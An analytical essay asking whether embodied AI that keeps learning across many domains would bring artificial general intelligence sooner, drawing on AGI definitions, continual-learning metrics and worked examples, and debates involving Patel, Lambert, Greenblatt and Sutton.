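# Would embodied AI that learns continuously across many domains speed progress toward artificial general intelligence?

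## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. In the best-known approach to building it, a company uses data centres to train a very large neural network on text, images and computer work, then releases the finished model. Some researchers think AI would reach general intelligence sooner if, like people, it acted through a body, picked up very different kinds of skills and kept learning for life. Others expect more of the ordinary training to produce AGI first.

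As stated, the proposal is hard to judge because it combines embodiment, learning across many domains, and continuous learning in a single claim. Researchers also define artificial general intelligence in incompatible ways, and the claim about speed has no stated alternative for comparison.

### How a model learns, and when it stops

A neural network is a very large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit influences another. Transformer's early 2026 explainer *Teaching AI to learn* describes how the weights start out random and training adjusts them bit by bit until inputs lead to useful outputs. Training begins with a broad round called pretraining, followed by narrower fine-tuning, which for chatbots often uses people's ratings of the answers. The developer then freezes the weights and releases the model, and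 nothing a user types after that changes them.

Chatbots seem to remember their users because software stores notes from earlier chats in a separate database, which the model consults when needed, much as it would an attached file, according to Transformer. The material a model is processing at any moment is called its context, and adapting to that material without changing the weights is called in-context learning. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, could handle a context of about 2 million tokens (word fragments), or some 25 novels. Another workaround is to train a low-rank adapter, a small set of new weights, on top of the frozen ones. This works better for small updates than for large changes in skill.

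Continual learning means acquiring new skills or knowledge one after another, after initial training, while keeping the old. In the strict sense, the model's weights keep changing while it is in use. A correction made on Monday would still hold on Friday without the system having to look up a note, and the system could learn things that are hard to write down, such as how hard to pull a sticking drawer. But because old and new skills share the same weights, new training can overwrite old abilities, sometimes suddenly and almost completely. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Users could also teach the system bad habits. The computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos in January 2026 that safety tests run before release may no longer be valid for a model that has kept learning since.

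Researchers disagree about whether continuous learning must change a model's own parameters. In *Toward Embodied AGI*, Wang and Sun (2025) define lifelong learning as a model continually updating its parameters rather than relying on an external store. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) likewise treat huge contexts as a workaround that takes a lot of compute and is inadequate for tasks that build up over days or weeks. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind say that AI systems should learn and retain new skills over time, but they propose to score what the whole system can do, including its built-in tools, regardless of how it does it. A model with frozen weights and an excellent external memory could therefore pass their memory tests. If external memory turns out to be good enough, AGI may require learning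 on the job but not changes to the model's weights.

### A body, breadth, and continued learning

Embodied AI senses and acts through a body, physical or simulated, but having a body does not mean it can learn new tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, gives the example of a factory arm that is programmed to weld the same joint on a car frame thousands of times and will never learn another job.

A multi-domain system works across many kinds of task, setting or body. An ordinary chatbot is multi-domain because it can do many kinds of task with the same weights, such as drafting a contract, finding a bug and translating a poem. But it has no body, and because its weights are frozen, it learns nothing lasting from these tasks.

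The algorithms that choose posts on social media are the nearest everyday example of continual learning without a body or multiple domains. They adjust to users' interests in real time, which Transformer describes as "kind of" continual learning. They fit the definition only loosely, because it matters little if they forget what users liked last year.

Most current robot research combines embodiment with some breadth. It uses vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. One widely used example is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts: a vision encoder with about 400 million weights, a language model with about 2 billion, and a smaller network of about 300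 million that produces short runs of movement. A VLA model's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it further, so an impressive demonstration is not evidence that continual learning helps. Similarly, a chatbot that learned every day from its users would not be evidence that having a body helps.

### Definitions that settle the matter in advance

Whether AGI needs any of this depends heavily on what AGI means. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine definitions. The researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term, meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, with or without a body. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Much valuable work is physical, but Morris and colleagues doubt that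 OpenAI meant to include it, because the company had shut its robotics division in 2021. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus includes physical work in his five tests, one of which is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Morris and colleagues hold that physical skill makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI, whereas the ability to learn new tasks is.

Hendrycks and colleagues turn a similar position into a score. They define AGI as matching a well-educated adult on ten components of cognition, each worth 10 percent. They deliberately leave out motor skill and touch but include long-term memory storage, the capability to keep learning new information. Examples include recalling the plot of a draft the user shared yesterday or applying a formatting rule agreed earlier in the week. In October 2025 they gave GPT-5 a total of 57 percent and a zero on this component.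 A system that stays at zero there cannot pass 90 percent, however well it scores on the other nine. Continual learning is thus necessary for AGI under this definition because of how the components were chosen, rather than because of experimental evidence.

Other definitions of AGI require a body. Wang and Sun's "Embodied AGI" must perform diverse, open-ended tasks in the real world at human level. *Physical AI* (2026) includes all three properties in its definition of "Physical AGI", which must act reliably in the physical world, solve unfamiliar problems across many domains, and acquire new competence when its existing knowledge is insufficient. Embodiment is necessary for AGI in this sense by definition, which is no reason to expect AGI sooner. If anything, the extra requirement pushes the date back, since an AI that could do every desk job would not qualify until it could also do physical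 work. Two forecasting questions with nearly identical titles differ on this requirement. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires a robot to assemble a model car, while Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* does not require a robot.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that "any cognitive task", the wording of Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, excludes physical tasks such as locomotion and so is not really general. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. The objection seems right about the word "general", but it doesn't settle whether embodied AI that learns continuously across many domains would speed progress toward AGI.

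A test of the claim should first fix a definition of AGI, then ask whether embodied, continual learning would bring it sooner. The question is more informative if AGI means matching people at cognitive work only. If the definition includes physical work, somebody has to train robots at some point, and the only open questions are how and when.

### Necessary, sufficient, or faster

Something is necessary for AGI if AGI cannot arrive without it, and sufficient if it is enough on its own. It accelerates AGI if AGI arrives earlier with it than without it. People often confuse these claims, but one can be true without the others. Suppose that digital training alone would reach AGI in 2045 and that adding robots would make it 2040 (both dates are invented). Robots would then accelerate AGI without being necessary for it. If continual learning is necessary but takes only six months to add once everything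 else is in place, starting on it today would save almost no time. Sufficiency is a much stronger claim than either necessity or acceleration, because a household robot might learn new chores for a decade without ever being able to prove a theorem.

Morris and colleagues do not require embodiment for AGI, but they allow that some cognitive tasks may call for knowledge that only a body can supply, which would make embodiment critical on some paths to AGI. They say the ability to learn new skills may "particularly accelerate progress" towards the next level of performance. This is close to the claim at issue here, but they offer it as a conjecture, without experimental evidence.

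Embodied AI would speed progress only if it led to faster progress than spending the same money and time on ordinary training, such as bigger pretraining runs, more trial-and-error practice on digital tasks, and longer contexts. Yearly improvement in a robotics programme isn't enough to show this, because its engineers, chips and budget could have gone to ordinary training, which also keeps improving.

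Zhu and colleagues ran a small version of the right comparison. They trained two copies of the model π0.5 on five tasks for a single robot arm, including stacking bowls, pressing a button and folding a towel. One copy learned the tasks in sequence, with some replay, meaning that stored examples of old tasks were mixed into the training on each new one. The other learned all five at once. Each copy trained for 24,000 steps. The sequential learner finished with an average score of 97.2 out of 100, and the joint learner with 82.6. Most of that gap comes from the button task, where the joint learner scored only 33.3. On five tasks for two arms, though, the sequential learner was ahead on every task and averaged 97.2 against 83.2. This is decent evidence that learning in sequence doesn't have to waste training steps, but it covers only ten robot skills, which is very far from general intelligence.

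### Retention, transfer, acceleration

The full claim holds only if a system retains what it learns in use, that learning helps with other tasks and other bodies, and it raises general abilities faster than the ordinary alternative would. Each of these conditions needs its own kind of evidence.

Retention is the easiest to test. Researchers train a system on tasks in order, then go back and test the early ones. Results so far are mixed. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports little forgetting, whereas Zhu and colleagues, working with physical arms, found that early skills almost disappeared when they used no replay. A retention test also has to measure plasticity, the ability to go on learning new things, because a frozen network forgets nothing but can't learn anything new.

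The basic test of transfer compares two learners on the same new task, one that has trained on other tasks and one that hasn't. To test transfer between bodies, researchers train a model on one robot and try it on another. But Zhu and colleagues warn that developers often include the standard test tasks in a VLA model's pretraining data, so experimenters who see a good score may mistake the revival of an old skill for new learning.

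Whether embodied, continual learning speeds progress is hard to test. The cleanest test would start from two copies of one model, give one embodied, continual training and the other equally expensive ordinary training, and then compare them on abilities that neither training had targeted. Burnell and colleagues describe a suitable set of private tasks covering ten faculties, from perception and memory to reasoning and social cognition, with scores set against a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. If the embodied copy did better on reasoning or planning, that would directly support the claim. Less direct evidence comes from smaller experiments that add physical data to a general model, and from the record of what AI has achieved without bodies. That record bears more on whether embodiment is necessary than on whether it speeds progress, because it shows which abilities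 a frozen model can acquire without a body but not how quickly embodied, continual training would have produced them.

Embodiment could also contribute even if robots never managed to retain what they learn by updating their weights during use. Robots could collect experience in thousands of buildings, and their maker could pool it to train the next model, whose weights would stay fixed after deployment. A failure to retain learning would therefore count against continual learning in the strict sense but leave much of the case for embodiment intact.

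### Putting numbers on retention and transfer

The standard measures go back to Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. A system learns T tasks in order, and after each one the researchers test it on all of them. Write R(i, j) for the score on task j just after training on task i, and b(j) for the score of an untrained network on task j. Then:

Average accuracy = the sum of R(T, i) for i = 1 to T, divided by T

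Backward transfer = the sum of R(T, i) − R(i, i) for i = 1 to T − 1, divided by T − 1

Forward transfer = the sum of R(i − 1, i) − b(i) for i = 2 to T, divided by T − 1

Backward transfer compares the final score on each old task with the score just after the system learned it. A negative value means forgetting, and a positive one means that later tasks improved earlier skills. Forward transfer measures the head start on a task before any training on it. Here is an invented robot that learns to open a drawer, then to fold a towel, then to pour water, with success rates in percent:

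| Tested after | Drawer | Towel | Pouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Drawer training | 90 | 15 | 10 |
| Towel training | 70 | 80 | 25 |
| Pouring training | 60 | 70 | 85 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, about 72. The drawer skill fell from 90 to 60 and the towel skill from 80 to 70, so backward transfer is (−30 − 10) / 2 = −20, which means the robot lost some of its earlier skills as it learned new ones. Before training on the towel task, the robot scored 15 on it, compared with 5 for an untrained robot. Before training on pouring, it scored 25, also compared with 5. Forward transfer is therefore (10 + 20) / 2 = +15, which means earlier learning helped with later tasks.

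The same gap between forward and backward transfer appears on real robots, and it is larger. On single-arm tasks without replay, Zhu and colleagues measured backward transfer of −81.0 and forward transfer of +11.6. With replay, backward transfer rose to +1.5 and forward transfer hardly changed.

Backward transfer also has to be read alongside average accuracy, because a poor learner can look good on backward transfer alone. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tried 20 versions of a digit-reading task, each with the digits turned to a different angle. When they gave every version its own small network, learning one version could not overwrite another and backward transfer was zero, but average accuracy after one pass through the data was only 56 percent. Their own method, which stores a few old examples and corrects weight changes that would increase the errors on them, reached 86 percent, with backward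 transfer of +5 points.

Some papers instead report negative backward transfer, which reverses the sign, so lower is better. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the final score from the earlier one, which gives the invented robot +20. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) also reverse the sign in *LIBERO*, a set of 130 simulated robot tasks that many later papers use, but they average the loss over every later test. The drawer skill was down 20 points after towel training and 30 after pouring, an average of 25, and the towel skill was down 10. Averaging the two skills gives 17.5 from the same table.

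Forward transfer is worse, because papers use the name for different quantities. Zhu and colleagues take the score just after training on a task and subtract the score of a model trained on that task alone. Suppose such single-task models reach 85 on the towel and 90 on pouring. The invented robot scored 80 and 85, so its forward transfer is −5, whereas the original formula gave +15. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026) uses the name for the success rate just after training, with nothing subtracted, which gives the robot a score of 85. Liu and colleagues average the success rate over eleven checkpoints during training. This average is higher for robots that learn quickly, but it also has no baseline.

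The version closest to "accelerates" appears in *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026). It takes the average success rate over a fixed training period, A, and compares it with the same average for a network that learns the task from scratch, A₀:

Forward transfer = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If a network learning a task from scratch averages 0.5 over the training period and one with experience of earlier tasks averages 0.6, forward transfer is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, meaning that experience closed a fifth of the gap to perfect performance. This measures faster learning, but a network starting from scratch on one task is a far weaker baseline than a well-funded programme of ordinary training.

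## The theoretical case that learning on the job would speed progress

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case for learning on the job in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to clean up transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated their work 5 out of 10. It bothered him more that the score never rose. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things about what the audience liked. When Patel rewrote a model's bad paragraph and showed it the result, its next suggestions in that session were better, but the improvement was gone by the next session.

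Patel argues that written instructions don't make up for AI's inability to learn on the job. He compares relying on them to teaching saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing the next beginner a page of written instructions. No beginner would play well on the first try, however good the instructions became. Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in 2025, AI would take less than a quarter of white-collar jobs. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with Patel that the lack of on-the-job learning is a bottleneck, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed.

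### Information that only use reveals

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel's June 2026 version of the argument for the Dwarkesh Podcast, starts with AI companies' bet that practice on millions of tasks, in thousands of software environments, will produce general problem-solving ability. The companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

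Patel thinks this leaves out some of the most useful information, which turns up only once a model is at work, including what happens inside a customer's organisation, what people there want from the model, and which mistakes it makes outside the practice tasks. A company can't build this information into training beforehand because it doesn't have it yet.

The company also cannot have its models practice every kind of work in advance. Practice on code goes well because a thousand agents can attempt the same missing feature at once, each in its own identical copy of the software. Patel calls such work "grindable". Nobody can rerun an election or a court case a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision won it, and a new business may take years to succeed or fail. Learners in fields like these need high sample efficiency, which means learning a lot from very few trials. Patel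 estimates that today's models are about a millionth as sample-efficient as humans during training. What a model does learn from a rare trial stays in its context, so later sessions and other copies don't benefit unless someone moves it into the weights.

Patel's main example is computer use, in which AI operates ordinary websites and programs through the screen. Software can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item, yet in June 2026 Patel found that computer use had improved much more slowly than coding or mathematics. He points out that a thousand agents can't practise on the same Amazon checkout because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitation websites, but that takes a lot of labour.

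The example is weaker than it looks, because Patel himself mentions two other possible causes: pretraining includes less good-quality visual data, and video fills the context quickly. He also expects models to make rapid progress once they can build the imitation websites themselves. If that happens, ordinary training will have solved the problem without any learning on the job. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had argued in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that a long job such as filing taxes breaks down into clicks, menus and forms, most of which a developer can check and train separately. That approach works much less well for an election campaign, where even the winner may not know which steps were right.

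The companies may not need to train models in every field, though. In their optimistic case, a model with enough varied practice becomes good at learning new things within a session. Its poor sample efficiency during training would then matter less, because the model is trained once and used in billions of sessions. Patel calls this an open empirical question, which seems right, but his evidence against it is thin. He cites Amodei's remark that models trained on short inputs can do worse on long ones, and takes it as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't carry over to long tasks. But Amodei was talking about input length, and Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

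*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) also tries to infer the answer from what the companies pay for. They spend heavily on teaching models to use particular software, such as Excel and web browsers. Patel argues that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. But the companies may also be spending this money because they want revenue in the meantime. Patel concedes that it is also cheaper to teach a common tool once than to have every copy of a model learn it again.

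The researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes that humans have a special way of learning that AI lacks. In a comment on Patel's 2025 essay, Greenblatt wrote that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning can do the same. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt considered these differences of degree and thought both were shrinking. Greenblatt also thought that other weaknesses were holding models back on most useful tasks. In software engineering, for instance, they more often failed because they were confused or bad at acting on their own. If so, better learning on the job would do little to speed progress while those weaknesses remained. But Greenblatt was describing the models of mid-2025, and as the other weaknesses fade, poor learning on the job should account for more of the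 remaining failures.

If Patel is right about sample efficiency, robots lack an AI that can learn tasks with as little practice as people need. Patel notes that people can learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little training, so the hardware is already good enough for useful work. Without a more efficient learner, companies have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes. On this view, better learning would lead to capable robots, but it doesn't follow that robots would improve learning.

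### Can context replace changes to the weights?

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied to Patel in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He agrees that language models won't learn continually in the way people do, but sees no reason why they should. He compares AI to aviation, saying the industry gave up on building a bird some time ago and is trying to turn the Wright brothers' aircraft into a 737 as fast as possible. Models already pick up subtle context very quickly, and Lambert expects that with more context, more computing power and better tools, their behaviour will become indistinguishable from continual learning.

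In replies to readers of his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert said that developers don't have to update the weights, because models can learn in context. He conceded that Patel's proposal would make a better AI, but asked whether that matters if it is 20 years away. So his position is mainly that continual learning in the strict sense, even if it is the better design, might be the slower route.

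Text-based work may well fit in a model's context. Patel mentions the common view that new employees take six months to become worth their pay. If a job produced 30,000 tokens of text a day (an invented figure), six months, or about 125 working days, would produce 3.75 million tokens, less than twice what Gemini 1.5 Pro could handle. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* says context lengths are growing 30-fold a year and models are getting much better at using them. It also says very long contexts will be slow and expensive without a lot of progress in hardware and algorithms. Jobs that depend on video, such as a household robot's, would run out of room much sooner.

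Patel has two objections. The first is about storage. As a model reads, it keeps numbers for every token in a working memory called the KV cache, which grows with each thing it learns. Patel doesn't think this can continue across millions of users. He argues that people compress what they experience, which helps them generalise. The second objection is that summaries leave things out. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shortens long sessions into summaries. Patel found that it would often undo an improvement he had worked out with it because the summary didn't mention the reason for the improvement.

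Mowshowitz answers the second objection by suggesting that the reason be written into the code as a comment, where the model will see it before changing anything. For Patel's essays, he suggests starting each session with a collection of Patel's past edits. Models also seem to be getting better at using notes. *When Memories Get Good* describes a test that puts an irrelevant note about an apple in a model's memory. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, always brought up the apple, while Claude ignored it. The essay predicts that ordinary written memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, especially if developers train models to use it.

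The harder cases are skills that nobody can write down. One reader of Interconnects gave the example of a secondary-school biology student who becomes a doctoral researcher ten years later. The researcher knows more facts, but she also approaches problems differently, and a folder of notes wouldn't produce that change. Mowshowitz doubts even the saxophone example, and is confident that with enough attempts and the right equipment he could write a program that makes a robot play essentially perfectly. If he succeeded, he would show that a system can store a physical skill in code instead of weights, but months of engineering for one instrument is a poor substitute for learning quickly.

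*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. The comparison fits a model with no notes. A model with good notes is better off, but it still has to reread them each time it resumes the job.

### Pooling what many copies learn

Most of what an employee learns stays with that employee, but copies of an AI could do different jobs and merge what they learned, so that one model would in effect be learning every job at once. Patel thinks a system like this might become superintelligent quite rapidly, even with no further progress in algorithms. In December 2025 he passed on a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents could do the jobs and a central "hive mind" model could then train in batches on what they had learned.

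The argument depends on how many copies of a model are learning, how much each one learns, how much of that helps elsewhere, and how often it is merged. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies, each copy learns 5 lessons a day, and 2 percent of those lessons would help copies in other workplaces. The company merges the lessons into a new model every 30 days.

Shared lessons per merge = copies × lessons per day × share useful elsewhere × days between merges

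= 10,000 × 5 × 0.02 × 30 = 30,000

A copy working alone would learn 150 lessons in that time, so it learns 200 times as much from the others as from its own work. This multiple is the number of copies times the share of lessons that are useful elsewhere. Even if only one lesson in 10,000 were useful elsewhere, pooling would double what each copy learned.

But the multiplication counts a lesson again whenever another copy rediscovers it. Suppose the copies share U lessons (here 30,000), and K different shareable lessons can be learned from the work, each equally likely to turn up. The expected number of different lessons found is then about K × (1 − e^(−U/K)). The table gives this number for one 30-day period, with 10,000 copies and with 100,000.

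| Different lessons to find (K) | Found by 10,000 copies | Found by 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 29,600 | 259,000 |

If there are only 10,000 lessons to find, the smaller fleet finds nearly all of them in a month, and the larger fleet finds about 5 percent more. If there are a million, the larger fleet finds almost nine times as many as the smaller one. A company can choose how many copies to run and how often to merge them, but the result depends mostly on how much shareable knowledge the work contains, which is a guess. Patel expects diminishing returns. He writes that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but the millionth is unlikely to see anything important that the other 999,999 missed.

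Patel's two arguments are in some tension. To show that AI needs to learn on the job, he stresses how local most skills are. His example is a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one, given how that laboratory prepares its slides. The more local skills are, the stronger the case for learning on the job, but the less copies of an AI gain from pooling what they learn. Both arguments can hold if there are enough copies, but a lesson about one laboratory's slides won't help a consultant in another city much.

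Merging many separately altered sets of weights may also be technically harder than updating one user's set, as Patel acknowledged in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* in August 2026, though he expects researchers to manage it. The computation required could slow progress further. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, so a training run of 10²⁷ operations would equal more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning. If AI could match people's sample efficiency using the same amount of computation as the brain, a run of that size would produce something vastly superhuman. Greenblatt infers that AI will either remain less sample-efficient than people or need more computation for each example.

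### Periodic retraining as a rival

As with robots, pooling doesn't require a model to change while it is in use, because a company can train the next version on records of the last one's work. The writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2025), argued that much of the point of OpenAI's o1 model was to produce training data for its successor from the problems it solved, with the dead ends cut out. Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, described a gradual path in a comment on Patel's essay, in which the company fine-tunes the model on new data every week, and later every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work.

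Continuous updating beats regular retraining by a wide margin only if lessons greatly speed up later learning. At the invented company, if lessons simply add up, merging them daily instead of quarterly brings each one forward by three months at most. The gain is larger if lessons also help copies learn faster. Suppose one month's lessons raise the rate of learning by 10 percent and a quarter's by 30 percent. After a year, the rate has grown by a factor of 2.9 (1.3⁴) with quarterly merging, 3.1 (1.1¹²) with monthly merging and about 3.3 with daily merging, a modest advantage for daily updates. If the increases are instead 50 percent a month and 150 percent a quarter, the factor is 39 with quarterly merging and 130 with monthly merging.

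*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* objects that retraining improves the wrong thing. A company that trained its model on successful programming sessions every month would improve the model's general understanding of how software projects go, which the essay calls the world model. The model still wouldn't know the world state, such as where a particular project stands today. That is a fair criticism of retraining alone, but notes and long context are well suited to recording a project's state. Combined with retraining, they could cover much of ordinary office work.

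They leave out knowledge that is too local to include in a model everyone shares and too hard to put into words, such as the look of one laboratory's slides. A developer could fine-tune a separate copy for each customer. Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy product. But fine-tuning usually needs many examples. Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for other firms, points out that an employee may hear an instruction once and have to follow it from then on. The case that learning on the job offers something ordinary methods can't is strongest here.

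### Experience in place of human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue that human text is running out as a source of improvement in mathematics, coding and science, and that it can't contain discoveries people haven't made. They want agents to generate their own data by acting and observing the results, because such data improves as the agent does.

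Unlike a chatbot, each of their agents would have one long stream of experience, lasting months or years, instead of a series of short conversations. Each agent would also act directly on its surroundings and plan by predicting the consequences. Its rewards would come from results, such as a user's resting heart rate or a material's measured strength, rather than from a person's opinion of its answer. They argue that a human judge can reward only ideas whose value the judge can see, which limits what the agent can discover.

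An AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI has to do the same. Their evidence comes from AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

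AlphaProof is good evidence that trial and error can go beyond imitation, but it provides little evidence about learning on the job. A proof checker allows instant, perfect verification and unlimited retries, so mathematics suits repeated trial and error about as well as any work can. Silver and Sutton also count adaptation in context as learning from experience, so their argument doesn't require an agent's weights to change after release. An AI with frozen weights that ran an experiment, read the result and revised its theory would also be testing ideas against the world.

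They also concede that physical experience takes time, since nobody can finish a drug trial overnight, and suggest that this may act as a "natural brake" on how fast AI improves itself. They mean this as reassurance about safety, but it is also a reason to expect faster progress toward AGI from digital practice than from real-world experience, where digital practice is possible.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed make a more general argument, the big world hypothesis. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview about Oak Lab, the company they founded together, they say the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent therefore has to rely on approximations, and it can't store a good one for every situation. So it does best to fit its limited capacity to its current situation and refit it when things change.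 A delivery robot with a small memory would do better to learn this month's building well than to store a rough average of every building in the country.

*The World Is Bigger!* gives a reason to doubt that larger models will solve this by storing more. It treats the agent as part of its own environment, so the agent remains constrained whatever its capacity. Other mathematical versions of the hypothesis have often just limited the agent's size, which makes it hard to say what happens as agents grow.

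Sutton draws strong conclusions from the hypothesis. He and Javed call training on synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind their continual backpropagation algorithm. He also objects to the phrase "continual learning" because, he says, all learning is continual.

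The hypothesis seems true, but it implies only that a fixed set of weights will always perform worse than it could in some situations. AGI only has to match people, whose brains are also much smaller than the world. The argument is also stronger for robots than for mathematics, because a simulated kitchen leaves out most of what can go wrong in a real one, whereas a proof checker captures all the rules its proofs must obey. According to a summary of a Dwarkesh Podcast recording, Patel, who is sympathetic to Sutton, expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors of the kind Sutton proposes. If so, continual learning would arrive too late to speed up AGI.

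### What a changing model would cost

Separate weights for each user would be expensive to run. A chip must fetch a model's weights from memory whether it serves one request or thousands, so companies process many users' requests together. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to use the hardware efficiently. Someone with a personal set of weights might need over 100 times as much computing power for the same work. A large firm could generate enough requests by itself, and low-rank adapters would avoid much of the cost when the updates are small. But Patel also estimates that serving users takes 30 to 50 percent of an AI company's computing power, and that work currently does almost nothing to improve the model.

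Behaviour would become less consistent too. Copies with different experience would give different answers, and an engineer investigating one customer's complaint might not find the fault in any other copy. Updates could also damage a system's long-term memories. Baseten describes an argument by Millidge that these memories work like pointers to patterns inside a network. If learning changes the patterns, an old pointer may no longer lead to the right pattern.

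Testing is the larger problem, because pre-release results may no longer hold once the model learns more. According to *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, many methods for training models to behave well also assume a single, unchanging model. Patel suggests replacing pre-release testing with monthly or quarterly inspections. He also worries that pooling could spread a hidden bad habit from one malicious user to everyone. A cautious company would test each merged model before releasing it, which would bring back some of the delay that continual learning is supposed to remove.

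Competition, however, would push labs to release models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. Patel points out that if models learned mainly from their users, that delay would mean four months of lost learning, which a rival with a weaker model could use to catch up.

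## The theoretical case for giving AI a body

The arguments for continuous learning apply to software agents as much as to robots. The separate case for a body starts from the concern that an AI that knows the world only through other people's descriptions may lack something that more descriptions can't supply. Psychologists and roboticists were debating this long before chatbots existed.

### Symbols, robots and one-year-olds

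Most AI programs of the 1980s manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. A program could store the statement that horses are animals and reason from it correctly, though nothing connected its word "horse" to actual horses. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how such symbols could mean something to the program, and not only to the people reading its output. He compared the program to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually decipher it, as cryptologists have done with ancient scripts, but someone with no first language could not.

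Harnad thought the problem could be solved by tying basic words to perception. A system would learn which visual features distinguish horses from donkeys and attach the name "horse" to anything with those features. It could then learn further words from descriptions, such as "zebra" from "a horse with stripes". He suggested using a neural network to learn the features. This solution requires senses but not obviously limbs, and a modern model trained on captioned photographs already does something similar.

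Researchers disagree about whether models trained on text alone can represent meaning. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) holds that a system whose representations are linked only to one another, by statistical associations, does not represent what its words mean, even if its answers look right. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticising rule-based symbolic AI, not neural networks. When AGI is defined as matching human performance, the dispute matters only if the missing meaning eventually causes wrong answers.

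Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, went further than Harnad. His *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which says that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world. Its designer should therefore connect it to sensors and motors from the start. Robots of the time typically built a model of their surroundings, planned with it and then moved. Brooks left out the central model, arguing that "the world is its own best model" because it is always complete and up to date if the robot senses it often enough.

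Brooks's robot Allen worked in layers. The lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, so it dodged people and furniture. The next layer chose a random direction about every ten seconds, and the top layer steered towards distant places. Each layer connected sensing to movement, and the lower ones kept working when a higher one took over. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Brooks described such robots operating unsupervised in ordinary offices. A later history with nearly the same title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him objecting to the common reading that he wanted no internal representation; he allowed partial models of the world.

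Brooks also argued from evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first fish about 550 million years ago, but writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can move around and react to its surroundings. A similar argument explains Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and may seem hard mainly because people aren't very good at it.

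AI has since become good at language and mathematics without first becoming good at housework, so those abilities did not require physical competence. Brooks's defenders can reply that language models learn from text written by people with bodies, and so benefit from the results of evolution without repeating it. That seems right, but it also means that AI can gain these abilities from text without having a body of its own. If Moravec's paradox holds, a research programme that starts with the body is starting with the hardest part, even though people often cite the paradox in favour of embodiment.

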